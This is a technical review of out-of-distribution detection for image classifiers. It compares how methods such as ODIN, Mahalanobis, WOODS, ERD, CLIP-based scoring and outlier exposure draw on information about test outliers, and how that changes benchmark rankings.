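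Later methods make outliers from the network's internal features instead of generating images. *VOS* (2022), short for virtual outlier synthesis, fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each ID class. It then samples points that are unlikely under that distribution and trains the network to separate them from ID features. On object detectors, which locate and label objects within a picture, VOS cut FPR95 by up to 9.36 points compared with the previous best method, according to *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025).

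*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023), or NPOS, drops the assumption that features follow a Gaussian. *OVOR* (2024) lists its steps:

1. Compute the features of all ID examples.
2. Keep the examples farthest from their neighbours, which should lie near the boundary.
3. Add random noise to them to get candidate outliers.
4. Keep the candidates farthest from the ID data.

Some of the results can still land among the training examples, *OVOR* warns, and the network then learns to reject familiar inputs.

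Both recipes rely on a guess that unfamiliar inputs will have features just outside the ID clusters. Neither uses information about the test outliers, as long as nobody tunes it on them.

Synthetic outliers aren't always made from ID data alone. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to list objects that would be unusual in a street. They then used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to paint these objects into street photographs, and another model, Grounding DINO, to check and outline each one. The fine-tuning set contained no real outlier photographs, but the three models used to make it were trained on large outside collections.

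Their detector found 85.2% of the unexpected obstacles in one benchmark. VOS found 2.9%, and a detector trained on ID data alone found 25.5%. The outside knowledge probably explains only part of the gap, because VOS changes how a network classifies objects it has already located, while their method also trains the network to locate unfamiliar ones.

### Settings tuned on real outliers

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduces ODIN, which adds two steps to MSP. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax and shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the top probability. The shift tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of outliers.

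Temperature scaling alone cannot separate every outlier from familiar inputs. In the invented example from the first section, the clear cat and the house number had the same gaps between logits. Dividing the logits by T keeps the gaps the same for both images, so only the pixel shift could separate them.

Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 held-out images from each outlier dataset. They tried every combination of ten temperatures and 21 shift sizes, picked the one with the lowest FPR95 on those images, and tested on the rest. For a CIFAR-10 network and cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures, the share of missed outliers fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

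The Mahalanobis detector, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, uses outliers even more directly. It computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

S(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the feature vector of the input. Dividing by the covariance gives distance more weight in directions where ID features vary little. The full method also shifts the pixels, as ODIN does, and combines the scores from several layers. The last stage of this "post-hoc" method is a small classifier, a logistic regression that learns the weight of each layer from labelled ID images and outliers of the kind used in the test.

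With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as outliers, the distance computed from the last layer alone detected 54.5% of outliers. Adding the pixel shift and the other layers raised that to 96.4%, so much of the final result came from the parts that had settings to tune.

The paper also gives results for tuning with adversarial images instead of real outliers as the negative examples. Adversarial images are ID photographs with small changes designed to fool the classifier. The table shows some of the detection rates for a residual network (ResNet) when the detector accepts 95% of ID images.

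| ID data, test outliers | MSP | ODIN, tuned on test outliers | ODIN, tuned on adversarial images | Mahalanobis, tuned on test outliers | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 32.5 | 86.6 | 40.3 | 96.4 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 45.4 | 73.8 | 70.0 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 20.3 | 62.7 | 12.2 | 91.9 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 18.8 | 45.6 | 31.6 | 90.9 | 56.6 |

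The Mahalanobis detector lost 50 points and ODIN fell below plain MSP for CIFAR-100 and house numbers, but the change hardly mattered for CIFAR-10 and LSUN. Liang and colleagues had reported that the choice of tuning outliers appeared to be unimportant. They compared only real outlier datasets, so both findings can be true, but a published ODIN score is weak evidence of how the method performs without any suitable outliers to tune on.

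The ranking of the two methods changed less than their scores. The Mahalanobis detector tuned on adversarial images still beat ODIN tuned on the real test outliers in 15 of 18 pairs of datasets and networks.

Because of this tuning, Hendrycks and colleagues declined to compare their results with the published figures for ODIN and the GAN method, calling them "not directly comparable". They kept each test distribution unknown and used one detector for all of them. A method tuned separately for each of five test sets is in effect five detectors, and matching its average score in use would require knowing which kind of outlier was coming next. Outlier exposure uses far more outlier images, but under this protocol none of them comes from the test distribution.

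It is not hard to separate a method from its tuning on outliers. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) fix T at 1,000 and choose, from six values, the ε that most raises the scores of ID validation images. For the Mahalanobis detector, they weight all layers equally. With these changes and a redesigned output layer, their own detector came close to methods tuned on outliers and sometimes beat them.

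Tuning can also mean choosing when to stop training. In *OpenGAN*, Kong and Ramanan (2021) use the discriminator of a GAN as the detector. Their variant OpenGAN-0 trains only on ID data and generated examples. But after enough training, the generator's output becomes so realistic that the discriminator is useless, and neither the last version of the network nor the one with the lowest training error works. They therefore save versions during training and keep the one that best separates ID data from a validation set of real outliers.

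Choosing a version can be worth as much as training on the outliers. With Tiny ImageNet as ID data and four other datasets taking turns as validation and test outliers, OpenGAN-0 had an average AUROC of 98.4% when it worked on network features. The version that also trained on the real outliers had the same average. An ordinary binary classifier trained on them had 91.8%. (All three averages include the four cases in which the validation and test outliers came from the same dataset.)

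The validation outliers don't have to resemble the test outliers, but it sometimes helps if they do. A version of OpenGAN-0 that worked on pixels had an AUROC of 55.0% on handwritten digits when it was selected using CIFAR-10 images, and 99.3% when it was selected using house numbers. On street scenes, where the task was to flag unknown objects pixel by pixel, selection alone did not beat MSP. OpenGAN-0 scored 70.9% and MSP scored 72.1%, while the version trained on real outlier pixels scored 88.5%.

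All these papers disclose their tuning, most of them in the main text. But the disclosure is in the description of the experiments, and other papers copy only the numbers.

### An explicit reject class

A classifier can also be trained to assign outliers to an extra "none of the above" class instead of giving them uniform probabilities. With K ID classes, the softmax then runs over K + 1 logits, and the probability of the extra class serves as the unfamiliarity score. The extra class changes the training target for the outliers but adds no information. A classifier that learns this class from web photographs therefore has the same outlier exposure as one trained on the same photographs with the uniform loss. If the class is trained on virtual outliers, the classifier uses only ID information.

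Results differ on how well an extra class for outliers works. Hendrycks and colleagues found classifiers with an extra class less competitive than ordinary ones, even after outlier exposure. Bitterwolf and colleagues found almost no difference in the comparison described in the previous section. Kong and Ramanan found that the extra class did better than a binary classifier on whole images (93.6% against 91.8% AUROC) but clearly worse on street-scene pixels (75.5% against 86.1%). They suspect that a network with many classes to balance gives too little weight to the extra one. The extra class used by Ilyas and colleagues transferred from painted objects to real ones.

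Papers usually report a reject class because it is part of the architecture, but readers need to check where its training examples came from.

### Unlabelled data from deployment

A deployed classifier receives a stream of inputs, mostly familiar and some not. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, propose to train on that stream without labelling it. They model it as a mixture,

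P_wild = (1 − π)P_in + πP_out

where π is the share of outliers. Their method, WOODS, makes the detector accept as little of the stream as possible, on two conditions. It must still accept about 95% of a separate set of known ID examples, and it must classify them about as well as before.

An example shows why this works without labels. Suppose the stream holds 900 ID images and 100 outliers. A detector that rejects 5% of everything at random accepts 950 images. The condition on ID data stops a detector from rejecting many more than 45 of the 900 ID images, so it can accept far fewer than 950 only by rejecting outliers. A perfect detector would reject those 45 and all 100 outliers, accepting 855.

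In the main experiments, the outliers in the stream came from the same dataset as the test outliers. A second series used random web images as the stream's outliers instead, a setup close to ordinary outlier exposure with some ID images mixed in by mistake. The table gives the share of outliers that CIFAR-100 detectors miss when 95% of ID inputs pass, averaged over the same five test sets throughout.

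| Outliers in the unlabelled data | Outlier exposure, house numbers | WOODS, house numbers | Outlier exposure, average | WOODS, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, same dataset as the test | 1.6 | 0.5 | 18.9 | 11.5 |
| 10%, random web images | 79.6 | 71.7 | 73.6 | 54.3 |
| 100%, random web images | 46.5 | 62.1 | 45.0 | 46.6 |

Plain MSP missed 84.6% of house numbers and 79.9% of outliers on average. With 10% outliers in the mixture, outlier exposure detected nearly all the house numbers if those outliers were also house numbers, but barely improved on MSP if they were not. The first row also had twice as many training epochs, but that can hardly explain a gap of 78 points. WOODS performed better than outlier exposure on a contaminated stream, but lost this advantage when the auxiliary data contained only outliers.

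One can argue that this setting is realistic because a deployed system meets its own future outliers, and its owners can record them for free. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, calls the assumption behind WOODS the most realistic of any method it tests. It excludes a method with labelled outliers, treating it as an approximate upper bound. Yet the "wild" data in that evaluation are plant images mixed with the training part of ImageNet-O, a known outlier collection. Real streams may contain outliers that change from month to month, and in that case the second row of the table is the better guide.

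WOODS also relied on some labels. Katz-Samuels and colleagues used part of the outlier data for validation, which requires knowing which images are outliers. This validation matters because WOODS has several settings to tune, and the plant study needed careful tuning to keep its training stable.

Papers disclose the mixture because it defines the method, but details can be lost when later papers repeat the results. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) uses the same set-up, with the test outliers in the mixture. The scores it lists for WOODS match those of a variant with a separate detection network. Katz-Samuels and colleagues did not expect that variant to do as well when the test outliers differ from those in the stream.

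### Adaptation during testing

A detector can also train on the test data itself. Țifrea and colleagues give the example of a hospital that collects a week's X-rays and then updates its detector to look for a new disease among them. Their method, ERD, makes several copies of an ordinary classifier and gives each copy one arbitrary label for the whole unlabelled batch. One copy might train as if every image in the batch were a cat, and another as if every image were a truck. All the copies also continue to train on the correctly labelled ID data.

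The copies of the classifier are slow to learn an arbitrary label for an unlabelled image of a dog, because thousands of labelled dog images look like it. They learn the arbitrary label sooner for an image of an unknown class, which has no similar labelled images. If training stops before the copies memorize the wrong labels for in-distribution images, they agree on familiar inputs and disagree on new ones. The amount of disagreement is the unfamiliarity score.

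With five CIFAR-10 classes as ID data and the other five as outliers, ERD had an AUROC of 89%, compared with 82% for outlier exposure and 80% for an ordinary ensemble. In these experiments, half of the unlabelled images were outliers, and the test images were new samples from the same mixture. Țifrea and colleagues also report good results when the unlabelled batch is the test set itself, which means the detector trains on the same images it is tested on.

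Other systems could update after each input instead of each batch. The score of the thousandth image would then depend on the 999 before it, and results would vary with the order of the test images and the share of outliers among them. ERD isn't suited to updating this way because it needs a batch with at least a few examples of the new class.

Such adaptation is legitimate if the deployed system will do the same. However, the result does not measure how well the detector flags a new kind of input the first time it appears.

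### Hard cases: pretraining and class names

So far, a detector has counted as exposed if it trained on a separate set of outliers and learned to treat them as unfamiliar. Large pretrained models are hard to classify under this definition, because they may have trained on the test classes without learning to treat them as unfamiliar.

CLIP is the standard example. It has one network for images and one for text, trained on about 400 million captioned web pictures to place each image near its caption. To classify pictures as cats, dogs or trucks, CLIP compares each picture with those three words. If a benchmark uses guitars as outliers, CLIP's training data almost certainly included pictures of guitars and the word for them.

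On the definition above, CLIP is unexposed, because nothing in its pretraining marked guitars as outliers. CLIP was also trained on cats and trucks, and guitars could be made the ID class without changing the model. The argument for calling it exposed is that its features already separate guitars from trucks, which a network trained only on the ID data could do only by luck. "Unexposed" therefore doesn't imply that the test classes are new to the model, and a comparison with a network trained from scratch mixes the effect of the scoring rule with that of the pretraining. NPOS has results for both kinds of model, which helps to separate these effects.

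A model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a labelled dataset of about 21,000 classes, is a stronger case. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) fine-tuned such a model on CIFAR-100 and tested it on CIFAR-10. AUROC reached 96%, up from 85% for the best earlier method. If the pretraining labels include the test classes, the network has already been trained to distinguish those classes from the ID classes, which is close to the task being tested.

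Țifrea and colleagues found that this approach did poorly on unseen classes of clothing and house numbers, and on X-rays of unknown diseases, none of which look like ImageNet pictures. This result fits two explanations of why the approach works elsewhere. The pretraining data may help because it covers the test classes, or only because it gives the detector good features for the ID data, since ImageNet covers the CIFAR-100 classes but not X-rays. Removing only the test classes from the pretraining data would distinguish between these explanations.

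Fort and colleagues found that adding a single labelled image per outlier class raised AUROC further, to 98.7%, which suggests that pretraining and exposure differ even here.

Recent evidence from street scenes is similarly mixed. Ilyas and colleagues compared detectors by average precision, which here measures how well they find and outline objects. A pretrained vision-language detector, given only text prompts, scored 48.5% on road obstacles with no training on outliers. This is strong evidence that pretraining provides useful knowledge of objects outside the ID classes. Yet after training on the painted outliers, a conventional detector without language pretraining scored 57.6%, slightly above the 55.6% of a vision-language one. On the two other test sets, the vision-language detector was ahead by about three to four points. Explicit exposure could therefore provide much of what the pretraining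 did.

A detector can get information about outliers from class names, without any pictures. Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the names of both the ID and outlier classes, and scored an image by how much of its probability went to the outlier names. Suppose a picture of a guitar has logits of 20, 21 and 22 for "cat", "dog" and "truck". With only these names, "truck" gets 67% of the probability, which looks moderately confident. If "guitar" is added with a logit of 30, the three ID names together get 0.05%. A related word also works. If "violin" is added instead, with a logit of 26, the ID names get 2.7%.

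A detector given the names of outlier classes should count as exposed, even though no weights change, because the names give the detector information about what to treat as unfamiliar, as auxiliary outliers do. If they are the names of the test classes, they reveal more about the test than a disjoint set of pictures would.

Negative-label methods are harder to classify. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, select words from a large dictionary-like database that are far in meaning from the ID class names. The selection is guided only by the ID names, so it requires no knowledge of the test, and anyone deploying a detector could do the same. But a list of thousands of nouns is likely to include some of the test classes or their close relatives. The method resembles outlier exposure with a broad set of web pictures,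 except that it uses words instead, so the sensible label is "exposed through text".

The ChatGPT list used by Ilyas and colleagues belongs in the same group, except that the judgment of what would be unusual came from a language model. The list includes animals, and one of their test sets contains flocks of sheep, so the detector may have learned something about the test from the names. But the researchers found that accurate outlines around the painted objects contributed more to the gain than which objects were painted or how many.

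### The routes in order

The table lists the routes from those that reveal least about the test outliers to those that reveal most. The order is approximate because a route's position depends on how people use it. For example, tuning VOS on the test outliers would move it down to the sixth row. A reject class has no row because what it reveals depends on its training examples.

| Route | What enters | When | Disclosure |
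|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic outliers from ID data (GAN, VOS, NPOS) | A guess about where outliers lie | Training | Part of the method; any tuning on outliers may be in an appendix |
| General pretraining (CLIP, ImageNet-21K) | Pictures and often names of the test classes, not marked as outliers | Before training | Papers name the model; the overlap is hard to establish for web data |
| General lists of outlier names (negative labels, ChatGPT list) | Words that may include the test classes | Scoring, or making training images | Part of the method |
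| Outlier exposure with a disjoint dataset | Real examples of other outliers | Training | Part of the method |
| Names of the test classes (Fort and colleagues) | The identity of the test classes | Scoring | Part of the method |
| Settings tuned on each test set (ODIN, Mahalanobis, the original GAN experiments) | Labelled samples of the test outliers, used for a few settings | After or between training runs | In the experimental details; easily lost when others copy the scores |
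| Unlabelled deployment data (WOODS, main experiments) | Many test-type outliers, used to train the whole network | Training | Part of the method; labelled validation outliers get less notice |
| Adaptation during testing (ERD on the test set itself) | The test inputs | Testing | Part of the method |

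## How rankings change when outliers are used in training

Training on outliers can raise every detector's score by about the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged. It can also help with some test outliers and not others, so the best detector depends on the test set. It can help one detector more than another, or even harm one, which can change their order. Published tables often mix these effects, and averaging over several test sets can make a large gain on one set look like a general gain.

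### Outlier exposure on a common benchmark

OpenOOD v1.5 compares about 40 methods on the same tests. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, for 100 epochs. They ran each method three times and used its published settings when it needed special ones.

For the two CIFAR datasets, the auxiliary outliers come from 597 classes of ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, one of the test sets, and removed 203 that were related to CIFAR classes. For ImageNet-200, they used the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in ImageNet-200. On the full ImageNet-1K, they ran no methods that train on outliers because they found it hard to collect outliers that don't overlap with the test sets.

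The table gives AUROC in percent. Outlier exposure normally uses MSP as its scoring rule, so comparing it with MSP comes closest to isolating the effect of the outliers. The last column shows a strong competing method that does not train on outliers.

| ID data | Test outliers | MSP | Outlier exposure | Change | Another unexposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near-OOD | 88.03 | 94.82 | +6.79 | RotPred, 92.68 |
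| CIFAR-10 | far-OOD | 90.73 | 96.00 | +5.27 | LogitNorm, 96.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | near-OOD | 80.27 | 88.30 | +8.03 | Maximum logit, 81.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | far-OOD | 77.76 | 81.41 | +3.65 | G-ODIN, 85.67 |
| ImageNet-200 | near-OOD | 83.34 | 84.84 | +1.50 | Temperature scaling, 83.69 |
| ImageNet-200 | far-OOD | 90.13 | 89.02 | −1.11 | NPOS, 94.49 |

RotPred also trains the network to recognize how far an image has been rotated. LogitNorm keeps the overall size of the logits constant during training. G-ODIN is Generalized ODIN, from the previous section.

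Outlier exposure outperformed MSP on both CIFAR datasets, for both near- and far-OOD data. Compared with all the methods, it did well on near-OOD data and less well on far-OOD data. It had the highest AUROC on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, but was four points behind G-ODIN on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100. Both methods had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across three runs, so the gap is probably real, but three runs are too few to estimate its size precisely.

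Outlier exposure did much less well on ImageNet-200. On far-OOD data, 20 of the 29 unexposed methods with a result beat it, including plain MSP. On near-OOD data, outlier exposure was slightly ahead. RegMixup, which trains on blends of ID images and uses no outliers, reached 84.13% with MSP, about half the improvement that outlier exposure gave.

In all three datasets, outlier exposure helped more on near-OOD data than on far-OOD data, although near-OOD data is supposed to be harder to detect. One likely reason is that the near-OOD set Tiny ImageNet and the auxiliary outliers both come from ImageNet, so they resemble each other.

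The far-OOD averages also hide differences between test sets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with the same 597 classes serving as auxiliary outliers. Exposure improved detection on most of the test sets with new classes, but not on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The paper suggests this is because the digits look very different from natural photographs. MNIST is one of the four far-OOD test sets for CIFAR in OpenOOD v1.5, so a moderate average gain on far-OOD data can come from large gains on the other three.

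### Other methods that train on outliers

Three more methods in OpenOOD v1.5 train on the same auxiliary outliers, and they often trail detectors that use none:

- MCD trains two output layers to disagree about outliers. On CIFAR-100 it scored 77.07% for near-OOD and 74.72% for far-OOD data, about three points below MSP on each.
- UDG sorts unlabelled images into clusters during training. On ImageNet-200 it scored 74.30% for near-OOD data, nine points below MSP.
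- MixOE, the blending method described earlier, scored 88.73% on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10. This was slightly better than MSP but worse than KNN (90.64%), which needs no retraining.

In OpenOOD v1.5, outlier exposure scored 11 points higher than MCD on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, although both used the same outliers in training. Bitterwolf and colleagues found only small differences between methods trained with outliers, but they trained all of them the same way. The methods in OpenOOD v1.5 differ in both training settings and loss functions, and either could explain the larger gaps.

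### Scoring rules before and after exposure

In these comparisons, each method uses its usual scoring rule. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, instead applied the same set of rules to exposed and unexposed networks. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and averaged the results of five runs. The test outliers were house numbers, textures and four sets of scene photographs (Places365, cropped LSUN, resized LSUN and iSUN).

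The table shows the average AUROC over the six test sets. The published average for ODIN on the unexposed network is 90.88, but this repeats the Places365 score. The table instead uses 92.22, the average of the six individual scores.

| Scoring rule | Without exposure | With exposure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-ODIN | 97.21 | 89.84 | −7.37 |
| Energy | 94.53 | 98.57 | +4.04 |
| Maximum logit | 94.38 | 98.58 | +4.20 |
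| MSP | 93.41 | 98.57 | +5.16 |
| Maximum logit with ReAct | 93.26 | 86.89 | −6.37 |
| ODIN | 92.22 | 98.54 | +6.32 |
| Maximum logit with ASH | 89.26 | 98.49 | +9.23 |

G-ODIN was clearly the best of these rules without exposure but the second worst with it, so whether researchers would recommend it depends on which kind of network they tested. ASH made the maximum logit five points worse on the unexposed network but made almost no difference on the exposed one. The five leading rules on the exposed network are within 0.1 points of each other, so their order has no practical meaning.

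These changes depend partly on the choice of test sets. Zhang and colleagues leave resized LSUN out of their benchmark because its images contain obvious artifacts. On the three test sets that both benchmarks use (house numbers, textures and Places365), exposure lowers G-ODIN from 96.0% to 94.0% and raises the maximum logit from 92.6% to 98.5%, so the two still change places. But ReAct no longer gets worse, going from 91.1% to 91.6%, because its large drop in the table comes from the other three sets. Exposure still widens the gap between ReAct and the plain maximum logit, from 1.5 points to 6.8.

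Wang and colleagues also ran open-set recognition tests, in which the unknown inputs are usually held-out classes from the same dataset. With exposure, G-ODIN improved from 86.2% to 88.9% on average over four tests, and the maximum logit with ReAct improved from 90.0% to 93.0%, so exposure doesn't always harm these rules. But on the Tiny ImageNet test, the plain maximum logit fell from 81.3% to 80.2%. They also found that outlier exposure did poorly in larger tests based on ImageNet.

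### Why the order changes

Part of the explanation is that AUROC cannot exceed 100%, so a rule that starts at 94% has less to gain than one that starts at 89%. If exposure separates the test outliers almost perfectly, most reasonable rules will end up with similar scores, and the one that started lowest will appear to benefit most.

MSP in particular catches up because the outlier exposure loss directly flattens the probabilities that MSP measures. The overall level of the logits gives the maximum logit its advantage without exposure, but it adds little on these test sets once the model is trained with outliers.

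The explanations for ReAct and ASH are more conjectural. Wang and colleagues plotted the largest activation in each part of the network and found that, after exposure, the late layers separated ID images from outliers more clearly. ReAct's cap could remove much of that difference. For example, if a feature has an activation of 6 for an ID image and 2 for an outlier, a cap of 3 reduces the gap from 4 to 1. ASH removes the smallest activations instead, so it would preserve such a gap. This would explain both results, but testing it would require varying the cap on an exposed network. Wang and colleagues give a different explanation for ReAct's weak results, that it depends on a well-chosen cap and adds little to an accurate classifier. That explains why ReAct might not help, but not why it would do so much harm after exposure.

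G-ODIN's decline is harder to explain. Its output layer computes each logit as one learned quantity divided by another, and the detector can use the numerator alone. The uniform loss applies to the final probabilities, so the network could reduce its loss on outliers by increasing the denominator, without making the numerator more useful for detection. This is speculation, and it doesn't explain why G-ODIN's score on house numbers hardly changed (97.6% to 97.3%) while its score on resized LSUN fell from 97.8% to 83.4%.

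Changes in training can reorder scoring rules even when no outliers are used. When Wang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with Mixup, which blends pairs of ID images and their labels, MSP scored 87.8%, the maximum logit 86.6% and energy 83.5%. With ordinary training, the order was reversed. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examines the effect of training on detectors more broadly, using 21 post-hoc detectors and 56 ResNet-50 networks, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. Some of the reordering after outlier exposure may likewise come from changes in the network that have little to do with recognizing outliers.

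### A case where the order stayed the same

A more recent experiment found much less reordering. Shinohara and Aizawa (2026), in *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, then fine-tuned it for 50 more. They used about 300,000 small web pictures as auxiliary outliers. The table gives AUROC for the fine-tuned network without and with exposure. RankWeight is a post-hoc method that removes the dominant component of a network's weight matrices.

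| Scoring rule | House numbers | Textures | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.0 → 79.4 | 73.2 → 74.4 | 72.5 → 75.3 |
| Energy | 84.8 → 84.2 | 76.9 → 77.4 | 75.0 → 79.9 |
| RankWeight | 77.8 → 79.9 | 65.3 → 67.4 | 71.6 → 74.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 71.2 → 71.2 | 86.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 55.0 |

The order of the four rules is the same with and without exposure on every test set. The test set matters far more, since the Mahalanobis detector ranks first on textures and last on the other two. Exposure raised most scores, but by five points at most. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, which used the easier CIFAR-10 as ID data, exposure brought MSP to 99.2% on house numbers. The weak effect of exposure here may be why the order held.

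The order was less stable for other training methods in the same study. Trainable weight averaging combines weights saved at different points in training. With energy scores on house numbers, it did worse than fine-tuning when neither used outlier exposure (83.5% against 84.8%) and better when both did (85.4% against 84.2%). Shinohara and Aizawa report no variation between runs, so this swap could be chance. The change was larger in their own version of weight averaging. On Places365, RankWeight rose from 73.3% without exposure, behind both energy and MSP, to 82.4% with it, ahead of both.

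### A few outliers can be enough

Exposure helps most in one-class anomaly detection, where the ID data have no class labels. In a standard test, one class of a dataset, such as airplanes, counts as normal and the other classes are the test outliers. Researchers usually trained on normal data alone, because no sample of outliers can represent everything that might be abnormal.

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, challenged this view with a plain binary classifier, trained to separate the normal class from random pictures. They compared it with a hypersphere classifier, which tries to gather normal images around one point. If φ(x) is the vector that the network computes for image x, the hypersphere loss is

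- ‖φ(x)‖² for a normal image
- −log(1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²)) for an outlier

The squared length ‖φ(x)‖² is also the unfamiliarity score. An outlier with a score of 0.1 has a loss of 2.35, and one with a score of 3 has a loss of 0.05, so training pushes outliers away from the centre. Without outliers, only the first term remains, and the method becomes Deep SVDD, an older unexposed method.

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to more datasets in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*. The table gives the average AUROC over the classes of each dataset. CSI is a stronger unexposed method that learns from altered copies of the normal images.

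| Dataset | Deep SVDD | CSI | Hypersphere classifier, exposed | Plain classifier, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8 | 94.3 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet-30 (30 classes) | 61.1 | 91.6 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| CUB (bird species) | 59.0 | – | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Textures | 56.8 | – | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 86.3 | – | 87.3 | 86.4 |
| MNIST (digits) | 97.6 | – | 98.2 | 98.4 |

The hypersphere classifier differs from Deep SVDD mainly in that it trains with outliers. Using outliers added between 16 and 36 points on the first four datasets, but about one point or less on small grey images of clothing and digits. The choice between the two methods trained with outliers made little difference on any dataset.

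Both studies found that very few outliers were needed. Ruff and colleagues beat the earlier methods on ImageNet-30 with a plain classifier and 64 random pictures as outliers, and with 128 they came close to the best methods trained without outliers on CIFAR-10. Liznerski and colleagues found that about 256 were needed on ImageNet-30, but they were comparing with CSI, which scores much higher than the 85.7% that Ruff and colleagues had to beat.

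The number of training outliers also affects which outlier-exposed method performs best. With very few, the hypersphere classifier does better, because it learns to group normal images together, which helps it detect some abnormal images even without outliers. The plain classifier overtook it at about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet-30 and the bird images.

Liznerski and colleagues even trained with a single outlier image. On ten ImageNet classes, the best image gave the hypersphere classifier an AUROC of 79.3%. But they found it by searching for the highest score on the test data, so nobody could have picked it in advance. The worst image gave the plain classifier an AUROC of 26.3%, far below chance.

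Ruff and colleagues suggest that a detector can learn so much from a few pictures because each photograph contains many examples of abnormality at once, from fine texture to overall shape. To test this, they blurred the 64 training outliers, which removes fine detail. Detection on ImageNet-30 dropped quickly even with slight blurring. This supports the idea that fine detail matters, but blurring also makes the training outliers less like the sharp test images, which could lower the score by itself.

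### Where random pictures do not help

Random photographs are much less useful as auxiliary outliers when the anomalies are subtle, because a network can easily tell them from the normal images without learning to detect small defects. MVTec-AD is a collection of product photographs in which the test outliers have manufacturing defects, such as damaged screws. With ImageNet-22K pictures as auxiliary outliers, the hypersphere classifier had an AUROC of about 70% and the plain classifier 66%. Adding more pictures hardly changed these results. The best specialized methods reach about 99%.

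A varied set of normal images also makes the task harder. Liznerski and colleagues reversed the usual test by treating one class as abnormal and all the others as normal. Outlier exposure still worked, but it required more outliers.

Pretraining can change the ranking again. Liznerski and colleagues used CLIP without further training and compared each picture with two phrases, one naming the normal class and the other reading "a photo of something". This method scored 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 97.1% on the bird images, better than any of the networks trained from scratch with outliers. Fine-tuning CLIP with outliers raised these scores only to 99.6% and 97.5%. On MNIST, however, fine-tuning with pictures of handwritten letters as outliers raised CLIP's score from 59.0% to 96.0%.

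Implementation details can matter as much as any of this. An earlier study reported 56.1% on ImageNet-30 for an exposed classifier with focal loss, a variant of the usual classification loss that gives more weight to hard examples. Ruff and colleagues got 97.5% with the same type of loss. They could not inspect the earlier code, but suspect that its training batches had unequal numbers of normal images and outliers. The earlier result would have placed exposed classifiers below most unexposed methods.

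### Plant diseases

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* applies several methods to a practical task, recognizing diseases on apple leaves. The dataset has 15,675 photographs in five classes, one of them healthy leaves. All the detectors start from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Those that use outlier exposure also train on 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a set of images that ImageNet classifiers tend to label wrongly with high confidence. The test outliers are cars, textures and flowers, with flowers intended as the near-OOD case.

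| Detector | Auxiliary outliers | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | none | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Energy | none | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each disease class | none | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| WOODS | mixed with unlabelled leaves | 77.7 | 87.4 | 76.2 |
| Outlier exposure, MSP | yes | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | yes | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
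| Reject class | yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning both improved AUROC over their unexposed versions on all three test sets. The ranking also changed on flowers, where energy was about one point behind MSP without exposure and almost 13 points ahead with exposure. But the two exposed networks also had different loss functions, so we can't credit the change to the scoring rule alone.

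One detector trained without outliers did surprisingly well. It gives each class its own yes-or-no output, so it can output "no" for every class, which softmax does not allow. On flowers, it beat WOODS, and compared with outlier exposure it had a worse AUROC (79.4% against 82.6%) but a better FPR95 (74.5% against 84.7%).

A better scoring rule improved detection almost as much as outlier exposure did. Scoring images by their distance to the five nearest training images in feature space gave an AUROC of 81% on flowers with the network trained without outliers, and 98% after energy fine-tuning.

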